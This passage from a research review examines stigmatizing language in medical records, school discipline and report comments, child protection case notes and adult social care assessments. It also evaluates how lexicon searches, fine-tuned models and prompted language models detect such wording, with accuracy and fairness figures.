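The widest gap comes from a small study, *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, in which Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) annotated 754 MIMIC-IV notes. They labelled 62.3% of the 366 notes on transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients as stigmatizing, compared with 25.5% of the 388 comparison notes. Much of the difference came from misgendering, which they defined as wording that contradicts the gender affirmed in the same note. Without it, the rate for gender-expansive patients fell to 41.8%, and the adjusted odds ratio fell from 4.87 to 2.12.

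Xue and colleagues found the gender-expansive notes by searching for words such as "transgender", so they missed patients whose notes never mentioned their gender identity. Patients under 30 were the subject of 168 of the gender-expansive notes and 44 of the comparison notes. The analysis adjusts for age, race and language but not for diagnosis. Young people in a general hospital may be more likely to be there for a psychiatric crisis or an overdose, and notes on such patients contain more stigmatizing language anyway. The ratio of 2.12 could therefore be too high, although a patient's diagnosis would not excuse the misgendering.

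### Women

Counts of wording in medical notes have so far offered little support for a general bias against women, although many women say that doctors put their physical symptoms down to anxiety. In the Massachusetts study, stigmatizing terms were no more common for women than for men, and in notes on substance use they were about 1.1 percentage points less common for women. In MIMIC-III, the rate of doubting words was 1.25 times as high for men as for women, and the rate of stigmatizing labels was about the same. That analysis appears to test one characteristic at a time, so more alcohol and drug problems among men could explain the gap in doubting words. In the earlier credibility work, which covered a single clinic, doctors put women's words in quotation marks somewhat more often than men's (odds ratio 1.22), but used verbs such as "claims" about equally for both. Zolezzi and colleagues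 found no association with gender in Qatar.

In *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, Markowitz (2022) analyzed 1.8 million intensive care notes and reports that caregivers focused more on emotion when writing about women. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. Negative-emotion words made up 1.41% of the words in women's notes and 1.39% in men's. The word list also counts "pain" and "grimacing" as negative emotion, although nurses have to record both. In the notes, caregivers also paid less attention to the pain of Black and Asian patients than to that of White patients, which may be a more worrying result.

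Studies of pregnancy can't compare women with men, but they show what clinicians write about women. Hulchafo's classifier found "difficult patient" language in the records of 28.6% of 18,646 women giving birth, and doubts about credibility in the records of only 16. It was least accurate at detecting doubt, so the second figure is probably too low. *Stigmatizing Language and the Association with Patient‐Related Factors*, a conference abstract by Gwan, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), reports listed stigmatizing terms in the records of 9% of 1,433 pregnant patients with diabetes. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* found higher odds of such descriptors for Black patients in five types of maternity notes. Racial differences among women's records are therefore clearer than differences by sex in records generally.

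The lists may contain the wrong words. Sun and colleagues included "hysterical" among their descriptors and rarely found it. A doctor who dismisses a woman's chest pain today is more likely to write a politely worded diagnosis of anxiety than to call her hysterical. Finding such cases would require comparing what doctors first wrote with what turned out to be wrong with the patient.

### Disabled people

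Some studies cover psychiatric disability. In MIMIC-III, patients with post-traumatic stress disorder had 3.82 times the rate of stigmatizing labels, those with mood disorders 2.11 times and those with anxiety 1.67 times. The estimate for schizophrenia was 1.40, but with only 32 such patients the true figure could be anywhere from 0.67 to 2.53. In Qatar, by contrast, the rate of negative language did not differ significantly between diagnoses. One of the nine studies reviewed by Barcelona and colleagues scored how pleasant the words were in 1,608 notes by forensic psychiatric nurses in Ontario. The notes of 45 of the 55 nurses were positive on balance. However, the method gave "compliant" a negative score, so it measures something different from stigma.

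None of those nine studies focused on physical or intellectual disability. The nearest evidence on physical disability is about what records leave out. Morris and Kho (2014), in *Silence in the EHR*, read the records of 81 patients whose voice box had been removed. Only 16% of notes by clinicians other than speech therapists mentioned how the patient communicated, and 23 of the 81 records never mentioned it. A clinician reading such a record may not know that the patient needs a writing pad or a speech device, and could mistake silence for a refusal to cooperate.

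The evidence on autism is mainly testimony and argument. In *‘I’m not just being difficult . . . I’m finding it difficult’*, autistic parents object to "high functioning" because professionals who read it assume a child needs little help. *The Role of Language in Shaping Cultural Perceptions Within Healthcare* argues that inappropriate language about neurodivergent people contributes to their exclusion. Such accounts can explain how a label does harm, but they don't measure how often clinicians write it. None of the counts above gives separate figures for contested illnesses such as fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome, whose patients often say doctors don't believe them.

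### Whether the wording tracks real differences

Clinicians may write "refused" more often about some groups because those patients refuse more often. The studies adjust for this only indirectly. In the 13 million notes, the odds ratio between Black and White patients fell from 1.55 to 1.46 after adjustment for demographics and insurance, and to 1.29 after adjustment for addiction, severe mental illness and the clinical setting. Among women giving birth, it fell from 1.39 to 1.16. In both studies, then, measured differences between patients account for roughly half of the excess. In Chicago, though, the ratio rose slightly, to 2.88, when Sun and colleagues excluded everyone with a psychiatric or substance-related diagnosis. The Massachusetts gaps remained after adjustment for the severity of diabetes and of substance use disorders.

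None of these studies observed what patients did. Their measures of severity come from diagnosis codes, which are based on clinicians' own documentation, and the Massachusetts data don't include income. If discrimination leaves Black patients with worse insurance and more illness, adjusting for those factors also hides part of its effect. Sun and colleagues therefore reported unadjusted results as well.

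The objection is stronger for some words than for others. "Refused" and "not adherent" were among the most common descriptors in the Chicago notes, and both usually report an event. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that racial differences in adherence often reflect lack of money or distrust of doctors. Some of the gap they found may therefore be a real difference in missed treatment, which clinicians then blame on the patient. "Claims" and "poor historian" express the writer's opinion, so differences in patients' behaviour are a less plausible explanation for them. The Massachusetts researchers also searched for the neutral terms that guidelines recommend, and found no racial pattern in their use. If Black patients had more addiction or missed treatment to write about, neutral terms for these things would probably be more common in their notes too.

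Who writes the note may also matter. At the single clinic, notes on Black patients contained 1.52 more hearsay verbs than notes on White patients, but only 0.32 more after the analysis accounted for notes that shared a patient or a doctor. Much of the gap arose because Black patients more often saw doctors who write this way about everyone. In the Massachusetts notes, however, individual authors explained almost none of the variation. In MIMIC-III, the language clustered much more by patient than by author, which could mean that a few patients behaved badly or that each clinician repeated the previous one's description.

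Comparing notes with recordings of the same visits would be a better test than further statistical adjustment. The cause matters less for a model trained on the notes, because it can learn the association whether it arose from prejudice or from patients' difficulty affording insulin.

### Descriptions that are wrong

Researchers rarely check whether a harsh description is true, because the record is usually the only evidence they have. Misgendering is an exception, since the same note contains both the patient's affirmed gender and the words that contradict it. Xue and colleagues found such contradictions in 152 of 366 notes, or 41.5%. The structured gender field can also be wrong, because it often holds the sex assigned at birth.

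Patients report other errors. According to Barcelona and colleagues, the survey behind the 10% figure covered 22,959 patients in three US health systems, of whom 2,411 felt judged, offended or both. The main themes in their explanations included "errors and surprises", labelling and disrespect. Nobody compared the complaints with what had happened at the visits, and the survey doesn't give an error rate, but it suggests that patients object to inaccuracy as well as to tone.

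The label "poor historian" may be wrong because the clinician asked poor questions or failed to book an interpreter. In the 13 million notes, Hispanic patients had lower odds than White patients of having their honesty questioned, but 1.20 times the odds of having their ability to give a medical history questioned. The researchers suggest language barriers as a possible reason. They recommend writing "patient unable to provide a complete history", which at least limits the statement to one conversation.

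Copy-forward also spreads mistaken labels, and Sun and colleagues point out that later notes often draw on the first assessment of a patient. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reports that labels such as "difficult" and "disruptive" can be hard to escape, and quotes Hardeep Singh, an expert on misdiagnosis, on their "downstream effects". A doctor who expects exaggeration may stop looking for a cause too early. Singh estimates that misdiagnosis affects 12 million patients a year, but that figure covers all causes, not just stigmatizing language.

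### Effects on people who read the notes

Experiments can isolate the effect of wording because the researcher controls the facts. In 2018 Anna Goddu and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to read either a stigmatizing or a neutral note about a hypothetical patient with sickle cell disease. Those who read the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes towards the patient and chose less aggressive pain treatment, as Sun and colleagues recount. Differences in patient behaviour can't explain this result, since both notes described the same hypothetical patient. But the stigmatizing note contained several kinds of negative language, so the experiment doesn't show which of them affected the physicians. Doctors on a ward can also talk to the patient and form their own view, which neither the participants nor a model reading a note could do.

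*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* describes experiments in which clinicians were less likely to recommend treatment for a "substance abuser" than for a person with a "substance use disorder". A single phrase may therefore affect treatment decisions, which is a reason to take the finding about "abuse" in opioid records seriously.

Evidence from real patients is harder to interpret. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* found that stigmatizing language in birth notes was associated with 23–60% higher odds of outcomes such as caesarean delivery, infection and heavy bleeding. For wording that portrayed the patient as difficult or stressed the clinician's authority, the odds of heavy bleeding were up to nearly twice as high. Disrespect could contribute to these outcomes, for instance if staff ignored a woman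 who said something was wrong. But a complicated birth also produces more notes, more instructions and more chances for the patient to refuse something, so the complications may have led to the language.

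## School reports, child protection files and social care notes

Far fewer researchers have studied the wording of school and social care records than the wording of medical notes, and hardly any have directly counted expressions of doubt, blame or maligning. The best evidence comes from school discipline and one large collection of child protection notes. Many school and social care records also have to describe what a person cannot do so that the person qualifies for help, which makes it harder to tell when a description goes beyond what the facts require.

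### Discipline referrals

When a US teacher sends a pupil to the school office, the teacher usually fills in a referral with a category for the offence and a short written account. Another adult could confirm a fight or a theft, but "defiance" is the teacher's judgement of the pupil's attitude, and two teachers could disagree about the same remark. According to EdSurge's *When a Tiny Fraction of Teachers File Most School Discipline Referrals* (2023), the racial gap in referrals comes particularly from defiance and interpersonal offences. The research covered a California district where, according to the University of Maryland's *Discouraging Math*, 5% of teachers made nearly 35% of referrals. A model trained on that district's referrals would learn disproportionately from the way a few teachers describe pupils.

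Pupils' behaviour may also differ, so the most useful evidence comes from an experiment that held it constant. Brookings, a US think tank, describes how more than 1,300 teachers from nearly 300 schools each watched a video of a boy misbehaving and wrote down what he had done. Researchers rated the descriptions for blame, separating words like "disobedient" from more sympathetic ones like "defeated". They found that teachers treated the boys differently by race, although all acted out the same misbehaviour. Unlike Goddu's experiment with doctors, which tested how stigmatizing notes affect readers, this one tested the writers.

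Real referrals are harder to interpret. Researchers who analyzed 3.5 million referral comments report in The Conversation that teachers wrote more about Black pupils than about White pupils, and used more negative-emotion words such as "disrespectful" and more verbs such as "hit". They found the opposite for Asian and Hispanic pupils, and more of both kinds of word for boys than for girls. Their article does not give the size of these differences, and with this many comments even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. "Hit" also describes an event, so part of the difference may lie in what the pupils did.

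Two recent dissertations compare what teachers write with the category the school assigns. *Office Discipline Referral Narratives, Context, and Categorization* (Bush, 2026) found that disabled pupils in a Washington state district received far more than their share of referrals. The categories matched the written accounts about equally often for disabled pupils and others, but there were large differences within some categories, and vague categories hid what had happened. Staff therefore do not seem to miscode disabled pupils' behaviour in general, though a matching category doesn't make the account fair. *Examining Language in Exclusionary Discipline Practices* (Wonnell, 2026) analysed referrals that led to exclusion at two Florida high schools. The main themes were subjective wording and descriptions of how often the behaviour occurred. A phrase such as "constantly disruptive" is hard to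 dispute because it doesn't refer to a specific incident.

### Report cards and special education plans

In *Gender and Ethnicity*, Kroes, Groeneveld and colleagues studied the comments that Dutch primary school teachers write on report cards. Children from a migrant background received the most negative comments, according to Leiden University (2023), and teachers more often told boys to be tidier and take more care over homework. One boy's report was negative in every subject except art, where the teacher called him creative but added that he could do more. Kroes and colleagues note that earlier research on such bias has been inconsistent.

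A French study accounts more directly for possible differences in pupils' work by comparing girls and boys at the same academic level. IPP, a public policy research institute, analysed the school reports of more than 600,000 final-year science pupils from 2013 to 2017. In mathematics, the vocabulary predicted a pupil's sex correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. About three-quarters of the gendered terms concerned behaviour, with teachers praising girls' effort and remarking on boys' immaturity. The rest concerned skills, with teachers stressing girls' shortcomings and boys' abilities.

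The gendered wording did not obviously harm the pupils. Those whose teachers used more of it did slightly better in the final mathematics exam, with girls gaining 0.8 ranks out of 100 and boys 0.4, and their choices in higher education did not change. Perhaps teachers who write this way also give more encouragement. A model trained on the reports would be exposed only to the wording, and it could learn to associate girls with effort and boys with talent.

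Special education plans set out a disabled pupil's needs, goals and support. They have to include deficits, because a school has no reason to pay for help with a difficulty it has not recorded. The next teacher needs to know that a pupil "reads two years below grade level", but a plan that says the pupil "will never be much of a reader" replaces that fact with a prediction. No one seems to have counted such predictions in a large set of real plans.

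The evidence on teachers' expectations is indirect. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), which tests AI feedback on pupils' writing, cites research linking stereotypes about learning disabilities to lower expectations. It also cites research in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraised minority pupils and held back substantive criticism for fear of appearing racist. A search for harsh wording would miss this kind of bias.

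### Child protection files

Child protection workers write mostly about parents, and often politely. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 9,719 case notes on 310 families at an agency in the US Midwest. The notes came mainly from a team that helps parents get their children back. A program that scores the emotional tone of words rated 86.9% of the sentences neutral, 9.6% positive and 3.5% negative. The researchers concluded that the notes were mostly descriptive.

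Tone is a poor guide to stigma. In one note, a mother visiting her baby kept talking about her case, and the worker "had to remind" her to focus on her daughter. The worker used no harsh words but still faulted the mother for being preoccupied with possibly losing her child. Saxena and colleagues also used verbs to score each person's power in a sentence. In a paraphrased example, a mother who "refused" to speak to a worker scored high and the worker scored low. A judge who reads that sentence may well hold it against her. Caseworkers scored lower than anyone else they dealt with, though the researchers warn that the measure cannot detect structural power and that the notes leave out families' own accounts.

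The group's next paper, *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023), argues against feeding such notes to language tools. It explains that investigators write at the start of a case, when they know little about the family, and record impressions and perceived risks. Some caseworkers note every detail of a child's mood, while others write only what is needed. Inexperienced workers may leave out their own mistakes. A risk in the notes may also be a passing event, such as a child being bullied at school.

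A true statement in a record can mislead. In one case, a parent told her caseworker that her home had rodents and that the landlord was slow to send an exterminator. The caseworker called the landlord but also carried out a home safety assessment, which put the infestation permanently on the family's record. A later reader who sees only "rodent infestation" may blame the parent who reported it.

Caseworkers also turn their impressions into scores. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) examined a structured risk assessment and found that workers' biases had become part of the ratings and that the ratings differed significantly from the risks described in writing. Developers therefore can't use the scores to check the text.

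### Mothers, disabled parents and victims of domestic abuse

The evidence about particular groups of parents consists mostly of examples. In one of the 2023 notes, a worker who dealt with the parents recorded that a case manager, her or his colleague, had ruled out joint visits because of the father's "mental health condition and history of DV" (domestic violence), and that the mother seemed upset. The violence is a good reason to keep the parents apart. But mentioning his mental health as well suggests that his illness also makes him dangerous, and the note describes nothing he did because of it. A reader could also take the mother's reaction as poor judgement about a violent man, when she may only have been disappointed.

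US agencies sometimes fault victims of domestic abuse for "failure to protect" their children. A worker who writes "mother failed to protect the children from domestic violence" blames the person who was hit. The worker could instead write "He hit her while the children were in the next room", which states what each person did. No study seems to have counted such sentences on the scale that large studies have counted stigmatizing language in hospital records. Disabled parents in the US are more likely than other parents to be reported and to lose their children, but these rates measure decisions, and the wording of the files could be more or less stigmatizing than the decisions suggest.

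### What care-experienced adults find in their files

People who grew up in care often read their files to find out why they were taken from their parents. The MIRRA project at University College London interviewed or held focus groups with over 80 people, including care leavers, social workers and staff who manage the records, as its researchers write in The Conversation. Files were often missing, or so heavily redacted that readers could not see the names of their own relatives. *Project MIRRA*, a summary from the International Council on Archives, adds that the language in the files reflects the prejudices and assumptions of earlier times. Some files are extremely long, while others cover a whole childhood in a few pages.

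Reading one's own file can help as well as hurt. Hughes (2019), who read hers at 23, calls the experience "a double-edged sword". The contents were hard-hitting, but they helped her put the past behind her, and some made her laugh. Accounts like these can't show how common stigmatizing language is, but they do show that people want a full record of their childhood as well as respectful wording.

### Language tools tested on child protection notes

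The largest study of such notes is *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, by Field, Coston and colleagues (2023). They obtained all 3.1 million contact notes that workers in one unnamed US county wrote between about 2010 and November 2020. They compared families in which caseworkers had recorded most members as Black with families in which they had recorded most as White. They looked first at the wording of the notes, then at how three kinds of software performed for each group.

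Field and colleagues found that caseworkers did not consistently write more about either Black or White families. Words about punishment and basic needs, such as "belt", "shelter" and "housing", were more typical of notes on Black families, while "heroin", "methadone" and "therapist" were more typical of notes on White families. Much of this probably reflects why the families came to the agency's attention. Other differences were more a matter of style. In notes on Black families, caseworkers favoured "whooped" over "spanked" and "informed" over "stated". Caseworkers often repeat what families say, so "whooped" may be a parent's own word. The study did not count language expressing doubt, blame or maligning, so its word lists can't show whether caseworkers disbelieve Black parents more often.

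**Risk prediction.** The county already used a tool that estimates how likely a child is to enter care within two years. Field and colleagues built one version from 818 pieces of tabular data, such as past welfare contacts, and another that also used words from the previous year's notes. They treated the 25% of children with the highest scores as flagged. The false positive rate is the share of children flagged among those who did not enter care:

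| Children tested | Data used | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14,417 | Tabular only | 20.8% | 19.7% | 1.1 |
| All 14,417 | Tabular and notes | 20.4% | 20.0% | 0.4 |
| The 4,133 with notes | Tabular only | 33.4% | 30.7% | 2.7 |
| The 4,133 with notes | Tabular and notes | 43.6% | 37.4% | 6.2 |

Field and colleagues conclude that the notes did not increase racial disparities overall and may have reduced them. This holds for the whole test set, but more than two-thirds of those children had no notes. Among the children who did, the gap more than doubled when the tool used the notes, and it flagged many more families, especially Black families. It also missed fewer children who later entered care, with the share missed falling from 40.6% to 28.2% for Black children and from 41.5% to 32.7% for White children.

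The wording of the notes may not be the cause. The model generally treated the existence of notes as a sign of risk, regardless of their content, which would encourage repeated investigation of the same families. Its ability to rank children by risk became slightly more equal between the two groups. Entry into care is also the result of a decision, so if the county removed Black children too readily, some of the predictions counted as correct would repeat that error.

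The clearest bias was in name recognition. An agency might use name recognition software to search a file for relatives who could take a child in an emergency. SpaCy, a widely used free program, found 73% of White clients' first names in case notes but only 61% of Black clients'. The best of the four programs found 98% and 96%. A missed name could lead an agency to place a Black child with strangers when an aunt was available. Missed names often had uncommon spellings or were also ordinary words, like "Precious". None of the programs had trained on the county's notes, so the bias came from elsewhere and was unrelated to stigmatizing language.

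On coreference, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing, the models' overall accuracy did not differ significantly between notes on Black and White families. However, the test covered at most 165 notes, too few to rule out a moderate bias. One model trained on the county's notes found slightly more of the problems in notes on Black families and slightly more of the treatments and supports in notes on White families. This pattern could easily be chance, since the test included only 71 treatments. If it held in a larger test, a caseworker using the software would see Black families as having more problems and less support than their files describe.

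### Adult social care

In adult social care, a social worker assesses what help an ill, disabled or older person needs, and the written assessment can decide whether they get it. In England, the Care Act 2014 and its regulations set three conditions. The person's needs must come from an impairment or illness, they must be unable to achieve two or more of ten listed outcomes, such as keeping clean or using their home safely, and this must significantly affect their wellbeing. People who can achieve an outcome only with significant pain or distress, or only very slowly, count as unable to achieve it.

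Small differences in wording can affect whether a disabled man gets care. An assessment that says he "washes independently" could lead to a refusal, while "washes without help, but it takes an hour and leaves him in pain" could secure his care. The first version does him more harm, even though it sounds more respectful. An assessor who wants to help therefore has a reason to describe his worst days and leave out what he does well. A model trained on many such assessments would be trained on a lot of text about what disabled people can't do, and might describe a new person in the same way.

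Social workers also record risks. The term "self-neglect" may blame someone for a dirty flat they are physically unable to clean. "Aggressive during personal care" may describe a woman with dementia who is frightened when a stranger undresses her, and the label could make care agencies reluctant to take her on. Nobody knows how often such wording goes beyond the facts, and research on AI in this field has mostly studied model-written summaries of the notes.

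### What differs from medicine

Hospital researchers can check each other's work on MIMIC, but schools and social services have no comparable public collection. Field and colleagues needed an agreement with the county, kept the data on an encrypted server and published no real excerpts, so other researchers can't rerun the analysis or search the records for language that Field's team did not count.

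Social care files also contain fewer measurements that could contradict a description than medical records do. A blood test can show that a doctor was wrong about a patient's drinking. A caseworker's file may include a drug test or an attendance record, but her statement that a mother was cold towards her baby can usually be checked only against someone else's impression. Exam marks let the French researchers compare pupils of equal ability, but they can't show whether a teacher was right to call a pupil immature.

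Doctors write partly to protect themselves, and so do child protection workers, who have a possible court case in mind. Under US federal law, a state must generally move to end parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the past 22 months in foster care, so a missed visit could be used as evidence. In one of Saxena's examples, parents who had missed visits while looking for housing insisted that they were "not lying" about attending a service, and the worker asked for documents. Field and colleagues found that notes written during an investigation greatly improved predictions of whether the agency would accept the family for services. Forms of "decision", "crisis" and "hearing" were among the words with the most weight. Caseworkers had written down the decision and their reasons for it, so a model could learn the agency's justifications as if they were independent facts about the family.

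Many of these records are about children. A six-year-old can't answer a teacher who calls him defiant, and he may not see the report until he is an adult, whatever rights he then has to correct it. Children also change quickly, but UK law requires agencies to keep a care file for at least 75 years, so a note that a child "hits other children" can remain on file into his old age.

### Models trained on these records

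Few models are known to have been trained on the text of these records. Field and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on the county's contact notes, excluding those in the test set, then fine-tuned it to predict which children would enter care. It was less accurate than simpler methods, perhaps because it could process only the last 512 tokens of a child's notes. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* also used case notes for prediction, whereas Moon's and Perron's teams gave files to general models that had not been trained on them. Agencies' existing risk tools mostly use tabular data. The Social Science Research Council reports that New York City's child protection agency uses risk scores to decide how closely to monitor families, but this doesn't show that a model has learned from caseworkers' sentences.

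There is even less evidence from schools. *DMP_AI* (2024) describes a system that analyzes the text of special education plans from several schools to find patterns in pupils' needs, but this is closer to counting words than to training a model to write. Developers do want models that can draft these plans. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) presents a system for drafting Taiwanese preschool plans and lists scarce data among the main obstacles. It reports that US special educators spend 6 to 10 hours drafting each plan.

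The closest thing to direct evidence of a model picking up judgemental wording is the weight a simple classifier gave to the word "paramour". Field and colleagues trained the classifier on the notes alone, and the word's weight was among the most extreme, though they do not report whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. "Partner" would give the same fact without suggesting an illicit affair. The classifier may have been responding to the presence of a new adult in the home, in which case "partner" would have worked equally well. To test this, the researchers would have to replace the word throughout the notes and retrain the classifier. They could also compare RoBERTa's descriptions of parents before and after its training on the notes, but they tested only how well it predicted which children would enter care.

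## Finding stigmatizing language in large collections of records

Nobody can read every note in a collection like MIMIC-IV, so researchers use software, from simple word searches to language models with 70 billion parameters. Several of these detectors score above 0.9 out of 1 on the researchers' own tests. Those scores depend heavily on how the researchers chose the test passages, and none of the detectors checks whether a sentence is true.

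### Searching for listed words

The simplest method is a lexicon search. A researcher lists suspect terms, writes a pattern that catches the variants of each, and runs the patterns over every note. For example, Landi and colleagues used one pattern to match "noncompliant", "noncompliance", "poor compliance" and "compliant". Their program saved each match with a 200-character window of text around it.

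Lexicon searches are very fast. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) timed several methods of finding stigmatizing language about addiction. A lexicon search took less than a thousandth of a second per note, while a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters took 4.8 seconds. At those speeds, one machine processing the 2.1 million MIMIC-III notes they searched, one note at a time, would need about half an hour with the lexicon search and almost four months with the model.

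A word search can't distinguish a "junky" cough from a person called a junkie. How often it produces false matches depends on the word list. Of the 42,641 notes that contained one of Sethi's addiction terms, only about 10% turned out to be harmless on review. Landi's list included broader words such as "happy" and "difficult", and the clinicians who read a sample of matches from obstetric notes judged fewer than one in five stigmatizing.

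### Reading the words around a listed term

Harrigian and colleagues searched for 89 terms, kept up to ten words on either side of each match, and then trained a separate classifier for each of their three categories. They describe the task as word-sense disambiguation, which means working out which meaning a word has in a particular sentence.

The released classifiers are of several kinds, and the simplest are useful for comparison. One ignores context and gives each term its most common label in the training data. Annotators saw disbelief in nearly all uses of "claims", so always predicting "disbelief" for that word would be right 93% of the time. Another, a logistic regression, adds up weights for the nearby words, so "insurance" next to "claims" could make disbelief less likely. The most accurate classifiers use BERT or ClinicalBERT to turn the listed term into a set of numbers that depend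 on the surrounding words, and predict a label from those numbers.

Researchers usually grade detectors by their F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are stigmatizing. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of stigmatizing passages that the detector flags. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

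A detector with a precision of 0.950 and a recall of 0.913 has an F1 of 0.931. If either measure is low, F1 is low too. Some studies calculate F1 for each label, including "neutral", and report the average, called macro F1.

Sun and colleagues used logistic regression to discard irrelevant matches in the Chicago notes, and it reached an F1 score of 0.935. Harrigian and colleagues point out that Sun's team didn't report a baseline score for a classifier without the surrounding words, so readers can't tell how much the context helped.

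Harrigian's 5,043 labelled passages from MIMIC-IV have become a standard test set. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* reduced the labels to yes or no and counted 3,249 passages, or 64%, as stigmatizing. That total matches the sum of Harrigian's labels for disbelief, obstinacy, negative descriptors and negative compliance. The negative compliance label accounts for 893 of these passages and covers even politely worded reports of missed treatment. A detector can therefore score well on this test partly by flagging neutral sentences.

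### Fine-tuning and prompting

Fine-tuning a model to detect stigmatizing language adjusts its parameters to fit labelled passages. A researcher can instead prompt the model, without changing the parameters, by writing an instruction, such as a question about whether a sentence conveys stigma, and may include a few labelled examples.

Three studies compared the two methods. Their F1 scores are not strictly comparable, because Landi's detectors assigned one of three labels (stigmatizing, privileging or neutral) while the others assigned only yes or no, and Sethi's classified whole notes.

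| Study | Test material | Fine-tuned | Prompted with examples | Prompted without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landi and colleagues | Obstetric passages, New York | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* | Harrigian's MIMIC-IV passages | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Sethi and colleagues | Intensive care notes, MIMIC-III | 0.97 | 0.89 | About 0.85 |

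Fine-tuned models performed best in each comparison, and they didn't need to be large. Landi's best detector was a version of GatorTron with 345 million parameters, fine-tuned on about 600 passages. Ordinary BERT, which was not pretrained on clinical notes, scored 0.95 after the same fine-tuning.

Prompting came closest to fine-tuning in *Efficient Detection*, where Llama 3 scored 0.90 with 32 labelled examples, while the best fine-tuned model used 3,543. The most likely reason is that the task was easier to describe. The prompt contained the suspect word, a description of five characteristics of stigmatizing language, and a yes-or-no question. Landi's annotators followed conventions that are harder to explain, such as marking template text as neutral, and they had to recognize privileging language, on which clinicians agree much less. A model can learn such conventions more easily from several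 hundred examples than from a short instruction.

In *Efficient Detection*, the prompted model caught about 3 percentage points more of the stigmatizing sentences than the fine-tuned model, but its precision was about 9 points lower, meaning a larger share of its flags were wrong. Prompting may be good enough if a person will check every flag, but less suitable if a program will act on the flags automatically.

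The wording of the prompt strongly affects how well a model detects stigmatizing language. Landi's 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.34 when the prompt contained only the passage and 0.78 when it also named the listed word. The annotators had judged that word specifically, so without it the model was probably answering a different question. In *Efficient Detection*, five models averaged 0.75 when asked a plain question with no examples. Flagging every sentence would score higher, at 0.78, because 64% of the sentences in that test set are stigmatizing.

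Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, tested two Llama models, without fine-tuning, on 3,643 hospital notes, about half of them stigmatizing. The results varied widely with the setup. With six examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model flagged 94.1% of the stigmatizing notes but correctly identified only 47.4% of the neutral ones. With no examples, the 3-billion-parameter model correctly identified 99.7% of the neutral notes but flagged only 2.0% of the stigmatizing ones. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed accuracy by less than three percentage points.

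The set-up may explain part of this poor performance. The prompt asked about a "sentence" although the models received notes, and the Llama models could answer only with a single letter. All the prompting studies also used open models released around 2024, partly because MIMIC's data agreement bars researchers from sending its notes to outside services. Current models are much stronger, so prompting probably works better now than these scores suggest, especially if a hospital runs a recent open model on its own computers.

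### Moving to another hospital

Landi's best detector scored 0.96 on obstetric notes from Mount Sinai in New York but 0.66 on MIMIC-IV summaries from Boston. The paper reports this as a 44% drop, but the decrease is about 31%. The loss was smaller in the other direction, with a detector fine-tuned on the Boston passages scoring 0.80 on those passages and 0.71 on the obstetric notes.

A detector can misclassify a word like "happy", whose meaning depends on context. In the obstetric notes, annotators marked it as privileging in "happy to go home today", neutral when an anaesthetist was "happy to cover" pain relief, and stigmatizing when a patient was "just not happy" with her room. A detector learns the mix of uses at one hospital, which will differ at another hospital or in another specialty.

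Landi and colleagues conclude that the variety of specialties in the training data matters more than the change of hospital. This is plausible, but the hospital and the specialty changed together, so their experiment can't show which mattered more. The sampling also made the Boston test harder. The test included five passages for each of 55 terms, and 13 of those terms never occurred in the obstetric notes. Roughly a quarter of the test passages therefore centred on words missing from the detector's labelled training data.

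Fine-tuning lost most of its advantage over prompting on the Boston passages. The best prompted model scored 0.62, slightly below the fine-tuned GatorTron, and the fine-tuned Llama model scored lower than both. The title of Landi's paper recommends fine-tuning over prompting, but the paper's results support this mainly for hospitals that have labelled some of their own notes.

Sethi's fine-tuned detector, by contrast, scored 0.98 on a balanced set of intensive care notes from the University of Wisconsin, slightly better than on the Boston notes it was developed on. Sethi and colleagues had labelled both sets with the same list of terms and the same rules, and most of the flagged language was stock phrases such as "alcohol abuse", which mean the same in any hospital. Detectors seem to transfer well when they target fixed phrases but badly when the meaning depends on local habits.

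All of these detectors were trained on US hospital notes. A child protection file that says a mother "failed to protect" her children contains none of the usual medical terms, and a school report calling a boy "immature" might not either. Anyone searching such records will probably need to label several hundred passages from them first, at least to measure how poorly an existing detector performs.

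### Unequal errors

A detector can also work better for some patients than for others. *Efficient Detection* compared recall by sex, age and race. Among the fine-tuned models, the largest gaps were 5.1 percentage points for sex, 10.8 for age and 6.4 for race (for age and race, the gap is between one group and the median group). With prompting, no gap exceeded 1.5 points. The researchers suggest that fine-tuned models learn imbalances in their training passages, most of which describe White patients, while prompted models are given too few examples to do so.

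The racial gap may be mostly noise. The whole collection has only 69 stigmatizing sentences about Asian patients, so a few missed sentences could produce the gap. The age gap is less likely to be noise, since even the youngest group has 303 stigmatizing sentences.

Xue and colleagues found a larger difference in false alarms. Their detector's rate of wrongly flagging neutral notes differed by 15.8 percentage points between gender-expansive patients and others. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap to 6.7 points with almost no change in overall accuracy. However, the test set contained only about 28 neutral notes on gender-expansive patients, so each note changed that group's rate by more than three points. Separate thresholds also require knowing each patient's group, and hospital records of gender identity are often wrong.

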